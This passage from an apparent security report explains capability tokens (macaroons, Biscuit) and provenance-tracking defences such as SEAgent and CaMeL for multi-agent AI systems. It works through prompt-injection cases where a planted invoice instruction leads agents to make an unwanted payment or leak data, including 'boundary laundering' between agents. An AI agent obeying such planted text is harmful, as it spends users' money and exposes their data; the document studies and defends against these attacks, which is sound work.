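*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature.

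The signature uses HMAC, a keyed hash, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or work back from the string to the key. A service with the secret key *K* creates a macaroon with the identifier *id* and signs it:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

Whoever holds the macaroon can add a restriction *r*₁ by using the current signature as the key for the next one:

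*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁).

A second restriction works the same way:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *r*₂).

The resulting macaroon contains *id*, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *s*₂, but not the earlier signatures. In one of the paper's examples, the first macaroon gives full access to a storage service, *r*₁ limits that access to items 100 to 500, and *r*₂ makes it read-only.

An agent that receives this macaroon can add a third restriction because it has *s*₂. It would need *s*₁ to remove or change *r*₂, and it cannot recover *s*₁ from *s*₂.

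When the macaroon arrives with a request, the service recomputes the chain from *K*. If the result matches *s*₂, nobody has tampered with the list. The service then checks that the request satisfies every restriction, so an agent gains nothing by adding a looser one. If a macaroon limits payments to 100 euros and an agent adds a limit of 5,000, the limit of 100 still applies.

When an orchestrator narrows a macaroon for a sub-agent, the new restriction affects only the copy it passes on. The orchestrator still has the broader one.

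A restriction can also require proof from another service. In the paper's main example, a macaroon for a stored item works only if a login service has recently confirmed that a particular user has signed in. The login service issues that confirmation as a second macaroon, which may last only seconds. A company could use the same mechanism to require fresh confirmation from an approval service before each payment.

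The main weakness is that a service needs *K* to verify a macaroon, and any service that knows *K* can also create one with no restrictions. Suppose a company gave *K* to both its mail server and its payment system so that they could check the same tokens. Someone who broke into the mail server could then forge permission to make payments.

Birgisson and colleagues considered this trade-off worthwhile in many cases because HMAC is fast. On their test server, computing an HMAC took about 3 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a public-key method, took 458. They also outlined a public-key version of macaroons for services that need it.

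### Biscuit's public-key version

Biscuit replaces the shared secret with pairs of keys. Someone with a private key can sign, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create one. The mail server and the payment system can therefore check the same token, but neither can forge it.

A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks:

1. The issuer writes the first block, which lists the rights that the token grants. It signs the block together with a new public key, and puts the matching private key in the token.
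2. A holder who wants to narrow the token writes a second block of restrictions and signs it with that private key. This signature also covers another new public key.
3. The holder replaces the old private key in the token with the one that matches the newest public key, then passes the token on.

The recipient can add a third block but cannot remove the second, because a token with only the first block needs the private key from step 1, which the sender did not pass on.

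Later blocks also cannot add rights. When deciding whether to allow a request, a service checks only the first block for rights. If an agent wrote a payment right into the third block, the payment system would ignore it.

Clever Cloud, the hosting company that created Biscuit, found macaroon caveats awkward because a caveat is only a string of bytes, and each team has to invent its own way to write and test conditions (*Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems*, 2021). Biscuit includes a small logic language for this, based on the query language Datalog. In an example from the documentation, a token grants rights over three files and takes up 249 bytes. A holder adds a check that allows only reading the first file, which brings the token to 385 bytes. The service then accepts a request to read that file but refuses requests to write to it or to read another.

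The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software body, now hosts the project, which has libraries in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript.

*Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in September, notes that token exchange normally needs an authorisation server at every hop and records earlier actors only for audits. In a macaroon or a Biscuit token, the restrictions that earlier agents added still apply at the end of the chain.

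### The invoice example with a capability token

When Maria asks for a summary of the week's invoices, suppose that the company's authorisation service gives the orchestrator a token for that task alone. The orchestrator narrows it before calling the mail agent. Written in Biscuit's language, without the signatures, the mail agent's token looks like this:

```
// Block 0, signed by the authorisation service
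user("maria");
right("mail/invoices", "read");
right("reports/summary", "write");

// Block 1, added by the orchestrator for the mail agent
check if resource("mail/invoices"), operation("read");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-04T10:05:00Z;
```

The mail agent can read the invoices until 10:05. It cannot write the summary. Block 0 includes that right, but the first check in block 1 would fail.

Suppose the planted text in the invoice leads the mail agent to send this token to the payments tool. The tool verifies the signatures and checks for a right to create payments. Block 0 contains none, and block 1 allows only reading invoices, so the tool rejects the request.

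In the original attack, though, the mail agent never contacted the payments tool. It reported an outstanding payment to the orchestrator, which sent the request onwards. The orchestrator has the broader token, with only block 0, so the result depends on what the authorisation service put there:

| Who asks for the payment | Block 0 covers only invoices and the summary | Block 0 covers everything Maria may do |
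|---|---|---|
| Mail agent, with the narrowed token | Refused | Refused |
| Orchestrator, with its own token | Refused | Paid |

Reducing the token's permissions at each hop limits the damage a compromised sub-agent can do. But the orchestrator itself could not pay because the first grant was narrow, and some software or person has to write that grant for each task.

The payments agent must also have no account of its own to fall back on. If the payment system accepts the agent's standing identity, the payment goes through regardless of what the orchestrator's token allows.

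The authorisation service must still identify Maria. Before it signs block 0 for a task that includes payments, it must check her limit of 10,000 euros and write it into the token. Otherwise she could obtain a valid capability for a payment of 12,000 euros.

### Designs for agents

Several groups have adapted these ideas to chains of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, proposes Delegation Capability Tokens, based on macaroons or Biscuit. An agent would add restrictions to its credential for a service before passing it to a sub-agent. The paper's example is a token for a Google Drive server that gives read-only access to one project folder. The sub-agent could add further restrictions before delegating part of the work.

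Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "meta-permissions", which would limit the permissions an agent may hand out. An agent can be competent to use a tool without being a good judge of which other agents should use it. With meta-permissions, an outside verifier could check a proposed transfer of permissions. The researchers offer these ideas as an illustration for protocol developers and do not include an implementation.

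*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), published in March, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which has working libraries in Python and Rust. The protocol has two token formats. The compact format is a signed JSON Web Token of 356 bytes for a single hop, and the agent that receives it cannot narrow its permissions. The chained format is a Biscuit token, to which each delegating agent adds a block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. The first block sets a maximum delegation depth, which is three by default. An agent can add a final block that records the result and the cost.

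In Prakash's walkthrough, a user's system grants the rights to search and to send email, with a budget of 500 cents. The orchestrator passes on only the right to search, with a budget of 100 cents. The search server checks the signatures and restrictions without calling an authorisation server.

Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a token with five delegations stays under 2.5 kilobytes and fits in an ordinary web request. Verifying it took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added about 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that spent almost all of their 2.7 seconds waiting for the model. The extra overhead of public-key signatures therefore matters much less for agents than it did for the web services that macaroons were meant for.

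The budget is only a ceiling on each token, and the verifier does not track what agents have already spent. An orchestrator with a budget of 500 cents could therefore give ten sub-agents 500 cents each, and every token would be a valid narrowing of the original. Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents.

*Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, takes a similar approach but describes permissions more precisely. Its tokens list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may pass. A macaroon's restrictions can be any text that the final service understands, so nobody else can reliably tell what the macaroon permits. The draft defines a fixed vocabulary of limits, along with rules for comparing them, so anyone who holds the chain can check whether one token is narrower than another.

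The next two designs rely on a central component to check permissions. DelegateGuard (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) keeps grants in a table inside a monitor that the model cannot alter. An agent receives only an identifier for its grant, and every tool call, message, memory write and delegation has to go through the monitor.

A grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the labels of the data the holder may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations ("sinks") it may use, and how many more times it may delegate. The monitor creates a child grant from a parent only if:

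- purpose(child) is the same as purpose(parent) or part of it;
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent);
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent);
- sinks(child) ⊆ sinks(parent);
- depth(child) < depth(parent).

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to another agent. That agent is allowed to transform the confidential clauses and send them back to the user. If a planted clause tells the agent to send them to an outside web address, the monitor blocks the request because the address is not among the agent's permitted sinks.

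The purpose is the least reliable part of a grant. Purposes are short names arranged in a hierarchy. The monitor does not work out from the text whether an action serves the user's aim, so a hijacked agent can declare the right purpose. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tried this, the attacks failed because the limits on labels and sinks still applied.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a system that issues a token for each proposed tool call. A policy engine outside the model checks the agent, the call and the session, then signs a short-lived token. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

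An agent can delegate such a token within the same session. If the parent token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with budget *b*, expiry time *e* and remaining depth *d*, the child's values must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

The sub-agent can take the same action on the same resource as its supervisor, for no longer and with no more calls. A supervisor with a token for the whole inbox cannot narrow it to one folder for a worker. A macaroon would allow that, but here the policy engine would have to issue a different token.

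AgentCap compensates with stricter rules about who may delegate. The policy must explicitly allow each pairing, such as supervisor to worker, and can set a maximum depth for it. The gateway checks the whole chain from the last token back to the first, without relying on an earlier result that the chain was valid. At every hop, it verifies the token's signature, compares the token with its parent, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token.

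*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, August 2026) describes the last design, a broker that combines token exchange with permissions that only shrink. At each hop, the broker issues a new token limited to the sub-task and tied to the agent that will use it. Agents also send every tool call through the broker, which checks the token and records the delegation chain.

| Design | What can shrink at each hop | How a sub-agent gets its token | What exists |
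|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation Capability Tokens | Anything a restriction can express | The delegating agent adds restrictions | Outline in a paper |
| Agent Identity Protocol, chained format | Tools, budget and lifetime | The delegating agent signs a new block | Python and Rust libraries |
| DelegateGuard | Purpose, data labels, operations, sinks and depth | The monitor creates a child grant | Python prototype |
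| AgentCap | Budget, lifetime and depth | The delegating agent signs a child token, within the policy's rules | Wrapper and gateway for MCP |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | Tools and resources | The broker issues a new token | Unreleased Python prototype |

### Stolen and cancelled tokens

A thief may still be able to use a stolen token even if nobody can widen its permissions, though narrowing them reduces what the thief gains. Biscuit tokens are bearer tokens, and so are macaroons unless a restriction ties them to something the thief lacks. In the original macaroons paper, the suggested restrictions include a network address and proof that the holder has a particular private key.

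Dantuluri and Sundi's broker ties each token to a workload identity, a credential that the infrastructure gives a running program so it can prove which program it is. If an attacker copies the mail agent's token and presents it from another program, the workload identity won't match, and the broker will reject the token. Only the agent named in a token can delegate it further.

The protection fails if the attacker also obtains the workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi tested this case, and the broker accepted the stolen token. The design assumes that workload identities are secure. An attacker who takes over the mail agent completely may well be able to use its identity, so the binding mainly helps when a token leaks through a log, a message or an insecure tool.

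Cancelling a token is harder when agents can narrow tokens offline, because the issuer may not know how many copies exist. Biscuit's documentation says revocation needs a record outside the token, which every service would have to consult. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, which avoids most of this problem, though a hijacked agent can still act within that time.

Designs with a central monitor can cancel permissions immediately. When someone revokes a grant in DelegateGuard, the monitor also refuses every grant derived from it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which a user cancelled a task and a sub-agent then tried to finish it. DelegateGuard refused all five attempts, while a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed them because the destinations were still on it. However, every action depends on the central monitor, and it is hard to share one between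 companies that do not trust each other's software.

### What the forgery and widening tests measure

The published tests mostly ask whether an agent can forge a token or exceed its limits. Prakash made 600 attempts against the Agent Identity Protocol, and it rejected them all. These were six attacks, each repeated 100 times:

| Attack | Plain signed token | Agent Identity Protocol |
|---|---|---|
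| Use a tool outside the granted scope | Stopped | Stopped |
| Delegate beyond the maximum depth | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Reuse an expired token | Stopped | Stopped |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Stopped | Stopped |
| Delegate without giving a reason | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Alter the token | Stopped | Stopped |

Because these checks are deterministic, the result is closer to six successful tests than to 600. The plain token had no rule about depth or reasons, so it could not have stopped the two attacks that got past it. The rule about reasons is easy to satisfy, because the verifier checks only that the field contains some text. In a separate set of 100 tests, the verifier rejected every attempt to add tools, raise the budget or extend the lifetime.

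Dantuluri and Sundi attacked their broker in 11 ways, which included trying to strip restrictions, exchange a token for a broader one, guess the signing secret, change the agent named in a stolen token, and use the child of a revoked token. The broker resisted every attack and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.

The 200,000 attempts are less informative than the 11 attacks. A random guess at a 128-bit signature has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right, so nobody would expect any of the attempts to succeed. Such a test can reveal a programming mistake, such as a code path that skips the signature check, but it is not evidence about the strength of the cryptography.

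The broker cut the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could reach from 8,100 to an average of 1.5. But 1.5 was the average size of the sub-tasks the test generated, so it is not evidence that real tasks need so few permissions.

These tests used no live model, and the broker treated each action as a pair of a tool and a resource. A real system would have to translate tool calls into such pairs correctly. The broker is a program of about 160 lines, separate from the product that VotalAI sells.

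*Delegation Without Trust* also reports that the broker blocked a confused-deputy attack. The broker checks the signature, the workload identity, revocation and the token's restrictions, but none of these shows whether the user wanted the action. So it must have blocked the attack because the action fell outside the agent's grant. Prakash likewise lists misuse within a token's scope as something the protocol does not address.

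### When the grant already permits the attack

Tran-Truong and colleagues examined attacks within a grant. They built five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code, and planted instructions in tool output, shared memory and messages from other agents. Testing three kinds of violation by each of these routes in each workflow gave 45 attacks, and they paired each attack with a legitimate action. With narrow grants, DelegateGuard blocked all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions.

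After one outside web address was added to the permitted sinks, as a developer might do for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor was unchanged. The other 15 failed because they depended on permissions that someone had already revoked. DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component to write the first grant, and it enforces that grant even if it is a bad one.

A fixed list of permitted sinks for each workflow did about as well as DelegateGuard against some attacks. In a test with 26 attacks designed to get round the rules, 18 leaked data when there was no defence, while DelegateGuard and the list each let three through. DelegateGuard was better at refusing actions after a cancellation and at stopping an agent from sending the wrong data to a permitted sink. An organisation that mainly fears leaks to outside addresses could get much of the protection from a list.

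The three leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks, because it checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation and sink, but not the content. If a grant allows an agent to post public comments, a harmless comment and one that contains a secret can match on everything the monitor checks, so it must permit both if it permits the harmless one.

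The same reasoning applies to Maria if she asks for this week's invoices to be paid. Her task token must then allow payments, and it may also allow a planted demand for 4,800 euros. The company could limit the token to known suppliers, but that would not help if the attacker had persuaded the company to add a false supplier.

AgentCap tries to close this gap by also checking where important arguments came from. It blocks a payment if the recipient's details appear only in text that the policy treats as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material agents read. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33.2% to zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

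These are single runs with every part of AgentCap switched on, so they do not show how much each part contributed. AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so the delegation rules played no part in the result. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested those rules separately by making nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in another session. AgentCap blocked all nine.

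## The case for tracking whose words caused an action

Suppose Maria asks her agents to summarise this week's invoices and pay the office rent of 3,000 euros to an account she names. Her task token must allow payments, so a demand for 4,800 euros planted in one of the invoices can pass the same checks as the rent, even though she never wanted to pay it.

Some engineers think software should check whose words caused an action, which would distinguish the rent, which came from Maria's words, from the demand, which came from a stranger's. Their method, information-flow control, labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label attached as programs copy, combine and pass on the data. A policy can then block data from certain sources from reaching certain sinks, such as payments or outgoing email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with access control, which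 allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. The paper recommends using labels in addition to narrow permissions.

### Authority and provenance in one decision

Surapani and colleagues keep the delegation graph and the provenance graph separate, but both apply to a tool call. The delegation graph determines whether the agent has any authority for the call, and the provenance graph determines whether the content that prompted the call was entitled to use that authority. A mailbox belongs in both graphs because an agent needs permission to read it and its messages can contain instructions.

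Surapani and colleagues derive three rules for the software that checks tool calls. It should track the source of every piece of text in an agent's context. It should require fresh authorisation before an agent that has read untrusted content changes anything in the same session. It should apply a stricter policy to arguments that came from untrusted content than to arguments from the user.

They illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point blocks both the salary lookup and the email without recognising the text as malicious. But the task allowed the assistant only to read the calendar, so a narrow capability token would also have blocked both calls. Tracking provenance adds protection when the task already includes the kind of action the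 stranger wants, as Maria's does.

Where the check runs also matters. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either refuse all such messages or let this one through. Software around the orchestrator can detect that the request followed from an invitation, but a sub-agent that reaches the email service by another route bypasses it. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks in both places.

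### How SEAgent follows a run

SEAgent, the defence in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, builds a provenance graph while agents work. It starts a new graph for each round, which runs from a user's request until the agents stop calling tools. At first the graph contains only the user, the first agent and an arrow between them. SEAgent adds an arrow whenever an agent calls a tool, a tool returns a result, a database supplies text, or one agent sends another a message. Each tool call gets its own node, which stores the call's arguments.

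Before the system runs, someone labels its parts:

| Label | Applies to | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy of the output | Tools, databases | General, personal |
| Integrity | Tools, databases, agents | Trusted, unfiltered |

"Unfiltered" means nobody has vetted the content or the agent. The policies refer to labels instead of individual tools, so a company can add a tool without rewriting the policies.

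A policy consists of an outcome, a path to look for in the graph, and a condition on the labels along that path. In words, the main policy against planted instructions is:

The system should refuse a tool call that would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity if a path leads to that call from an external tool with unfiltered output.

Of the remaining three policies that the researchers tested, one blocks outgoing email after an agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The other two block any call above low sensitivity if a path leads to it from an unfiltered database or an unfiltered agent.

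SEAgent checks the most specific policies first, and the first match determines whether it allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. When it asks, it shows the user the path and a short explanation. The user can refuse (the default), allow the call once, or always allow that pattern. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

In the original invoice example, where Maria asks only for a summary, the run looks like this:

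1. Maria's request creates an arrow from her to the orchestrator, which then messages the mail agent.
2. The mail agent calls the inbox tool, which has the labels "external" and "unfiltered". The result creates an arrow from the inbox tool back to the mail agent.
3. The mail agent reports an outstanding payment to the orchestrator, which sends a request to the payments agent.
4. The payments agent calls the payment tool, which has the labels "execute" and "high sensitivity".
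5. SEAgent finds a path from the inbox tool through all three agents to the payment tool, and refuses the call.

The last step assumes the wildcard in the policy's path can stand for three agents in a row. According to the paper, wildcards cover indirect paths, and one of its examples passes through two agents. But its published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, which would allow only one agent between the two tools. Anyone building on the design should test it on a long chain.

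If Maria herself asks for a payment of 12,000 euros, the graph contains no inbox, so no policy matches and SEAgent allows the call. Its policy language has terms for agents, tools and databases but none for users, so the payment system still has to check her limit.

SEAgent may also block the rent payment. If the orchestrator requests the payment after receiving the mail agent's report, the graph contains a path from the inbox to the payment. The graph shows that the invoice reached the orchestrator, but not which of the orchestrator's later requests it influenced. If the policy asked Maria instead of refusing, she could approve the rent herself. But choosing "always allow" would create a permanent exception for that path, which next month's planted invoice could also use.

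### Attack tests and the single confused-deputy case

The researchers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that gives each tool its own isolated model. They used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, and extended InjecAgent with attacks hidden in a database. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
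|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: planted text triggers a harmful tool | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: planted text steals data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: poisoned database | 50–80% | 3–55%, depending on the component that read the text | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The paper reports 0% attack success for every attack type it tested, including confused deputies, but its benchmarks contain only planted instructions and poisoned databases. The researchers found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they tested a single case, the smart-lock attack. They labelled the search agent "unfiltered" and the unlocking tool "high sensitivity", and SEAgent blocked the request to unlock the door.

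This confirms that the software follows its policy. It is weak evidence about confused deputies in general, since the same team devised both the attack and the policy. The paper also doesn't report testing SEAgent against the variant in which a trustworthy search agent passes on a request from a search result. The policy on unfiltered agents would not apply there, so SEAgent would have to detect the path from the search tool instead.

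On API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, or 5.1% of those that needed three or more tools. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia "trusted" to avoid this, but that would let planted text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. It would also conflict with the paper's own criteria, which class public sources as unfiltered.

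With SEAgent's memory component off, agents completed about as many API-Bank tasks as undefended ones. With it on, the average completion rate fell from 73% to 68%. The paper calls this difference modest, but the rate on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. One-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used about a third more tokens.

The tests with several agents looked better. SEAgent raised overall success from 72% to 74% in a travel scenario with nine agents and from 52% to 63% in a mortgage scenario with five, and it cut token use by about a third. The policy checks took less than a hundredth of a second. However, the benchmark gave too little detail about its tools to label them, so the researchers ran these tests without labels or enforcement. The results therefore show what the memory component does for a group of agents, but not how often the policies would block the group's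 legitimate work.

### Labels, defaults and memory

SEAgent's main policies rely on labels rather than on what the text says, so a wrong label can defeat them. The researchers had an OpenAI model and people separately label InjecAgent's 80 tools. Agreement was high overall, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. With the low rating, the policy against planted instructions would never apply to that tool. The researchers therefore have people review the model's labels.

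The labels are also coarse. Every message in an inbox gets the same integrity label, whether it comes from Maria's manager or a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open problem and suggests finer labels, such as one for each website that text comes from. Signed content from a known author could also justify a less restrictive policy.

Allowing unmatched calls by default is convenient, but someone has to foresee each kind of attack. For example, the main policy covers only external tools, so it would miss an instruction planted in a file on a shared drive if the company had labelled its file reader "local". Refusing unmatched calls by default would close such gaps, but someone would have to write a policy for every legitimate path.

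Memory between requests creates a different problem. If SEAgent kept its graph from one request to the next, a web search in the morning would make an unrelated request in the afternoon look suspicious. If it cleared the graph but let the agent remember the conversation, an instruction in a search result could lead the agent to do something harmful during the next request, and the new graph would not include the search.

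SEAgent therefore clears both after every round. It keeps past requests and tool results in a separate store, each with its origin. When a new request arrives, a model picks the relevant entries by number and cannot rewrite them. SEAgent puts those entries into the agent's context and adds their sources to the new graph, so old text keeps its original label. The drop on two-tool tasks suggests that this can hurt performance, though the paper doesn't establish whether the selecting model missed entries that the agent needed.

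### CaMeL's fixed plan

SEAgent can refuse Maria's rent because it tracks influence only as far as the agent that read the invoice. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks individual values instead. It also fixes the possible tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted content.
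2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

For Maria's request, the program might look like this:

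```
pay(account=landlord_account, amount=3000)
invoices = read_invoices()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", invoices)
show(summary)
```

The account and the amount in the first line come from Maria, so a policy can allow the rent payment. The program contains no other payment, and the invoice cannot add one. A planted instruction could still distort the summary, perhaps by adding a false urgent debt, but Maria would have to act on it herself.

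A fixed plan offers less protection when it needs a detail from untrusted text. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports a test in which a homeowner asked CaMeL to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access.

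CaMeL's data-flow policies are meant for this case. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that its designers added the tags because they knew that isolating the planner might not stop someone from changing the data in a correctly chosen call. A policy could refuse to grant access if the ID came from an untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar rule that forbids a payment if untrusted data has affected the recipient or the amount. The description of the homeowner test doesn't mention any such policy, so the test shows what can happen when the plan is the only protection.

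*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal model of information flow in agents, supports this reading. In the paper's example run of a version of CaMeL, a recipient's address that the quarantined model had taken from an email kept its untrusted label. The paper also proves that, in this model, changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. In the homeowner's case, though, the daughter's real ID came from the same message as the false one, so a strict policy would have refused both.

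CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully meet that standard. Suppose a program sets a value to "not urgent" and changes it only if an invoice mentions a deadline. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the value stays "not urgent" and can keep its trusted label, even though it depends on what the invoice left out. An attacker can also choose between branches that the plan already contains. If Maria asks her agents to pay any overdue invoice, a stranger can trigger a payment by writing "overdue" on an invoice.

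CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the first tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps, and a model checker searches every path through the diagram for violations. It can therefore enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If it finds a violation, it sends the offending path back to the planning model, which repairs the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

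### Losing the label between agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that it can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

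The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. The orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and planned the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction by passing from one agent to another. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents is exposed if one of its tools returns untrusted data and users can ask agents to pass tool results to each other.

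The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data and its tags. The receiving agent's program can use this data, but the agent's privileged model cannot read it. For example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the attached text to the attached recipient, without showing the agent's privileged model the text or the recipient.

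Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator passes tasks to sub-agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the combined drop was about 14 points. Most failures occurred because the need for an extra step became apparent only after the agent had seen some data, when its plan was already fixed.

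Those two models also gained the least, since at most 1.5% of the attacks worked on them without any defence. The benchmark probably understates their risk, because attackers who adapt their text have succeeded against every leading model in large public trials. Still, an operator using a strong model would give up a measurable amount of work to protect against attacks that rarely succeed. That makes more sense when the agent handles payments than when it handles meeting notes.

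Multi-CaMeL works only where each agent has one parent and all messages pass between parent and child, so it doesn't yet cover agents that communicate as equals or through shared files. The tests also ran without data-flow policies, so they measured whether planted text could add actions to a plan, not whether it could change a payment's recipient.

### Agents without a fixed plan

Many agents decide each step after reading the last result, so no program records which values an action depends on. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) explains that tracking is harder in these agents because a model can reword a planted instruction, base a decision on it without repeating it, or save it to memory and act on it in a later session. Searching the agent's output for the original text would miss all three. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, looks for these kinds of influence and detected more of them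 than an earlier label-based system on 400 test scenarios. It works offline, so it can help an investigator but can't stop a payment.

SafeFlow, by Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), intervenes while the agents are running. A model labels the request and the content that agents handle, for instance as access to credentials or as an external transmission, and the labels follow the work from agent to agent. SafeFlow lets harmless steps proceed but holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside or deleting files, until it has examined the whole path. It can therefore stop an attack in which one agent reads a secret, another rewrites it and a third sends it, even if each step looks acceptable alone.

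On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%. It wrongly blocked between 4.6% and 7.2% of legitimate tasks and added about nine seconds to each harmful workflow. When attackers also used techniques to bypass a model's safety training, up to 32.3% of attacks succeeded. These results aren't directly comparable with SEAgent's, because many of SafeFlow's test cases are harmful requests from the user instead of planted text. They do illustrate the drawback of having a model assign labels during the run, because a persuasive attacker can influence the records that SafeFlow's deterministic rules work on.

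### When everything becomes untrusted

Careful tracking can also make a system useless. Once an agent reads something untrusted, a cautious system treats all of that agent's later output as untrusted, and then the output of the agents it talks to. Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues measured it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using a simulation without language models. They generated thousands of tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sources of sensitive data, and counted how many calls ended up with the restrictive label. Labels for untrusted text spread by the same rule.

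With five working agents and four marked calls, the share of calls that got the label was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator than when agents communicated directly. An orchestrator relays every agent's data, so it collects all their labels. Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share of affected calls, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. But in the best-performing arrangements, the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

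No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, because some tasks depend on the marked data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. For Maria, this could be a rule that allows an invoice amount into a payment once it matches a purchase order. SafeFlow has a general version of this rule, which releases an action if its target is authorised and the task requires it. But whether the task requires a payment depends on what Maria meant, and SafeFlow has to infer that from records that a model helped to write.

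## The case for limiting which agents can call each other and keeping human approval

If the software required Maria's approval before paying anyone, it would not have to infer what she meant. Operators can add a check like this today, without new token formats or provenance graphs. Advocates would start with such measures because they believe most of the harm comes from settings that let agents find each other by default, give bots the same standing as staff, and let powerful tools run unsupervised. AppOmni attributes the ServiceNow attack entirely to settings that customers control, and says careful configuration is sometimes more effective than protective wording in an agent's prompt.

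### Small teams and discovery

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams that each do one job. That would have stopped the ServiceNow agent that summarised tickets from reaching the one that edited records. Customers can also make a powerful agent undiscoverable, which hides it from the component that looks for other agents to help with a task. Administrators can still start the agent directly.

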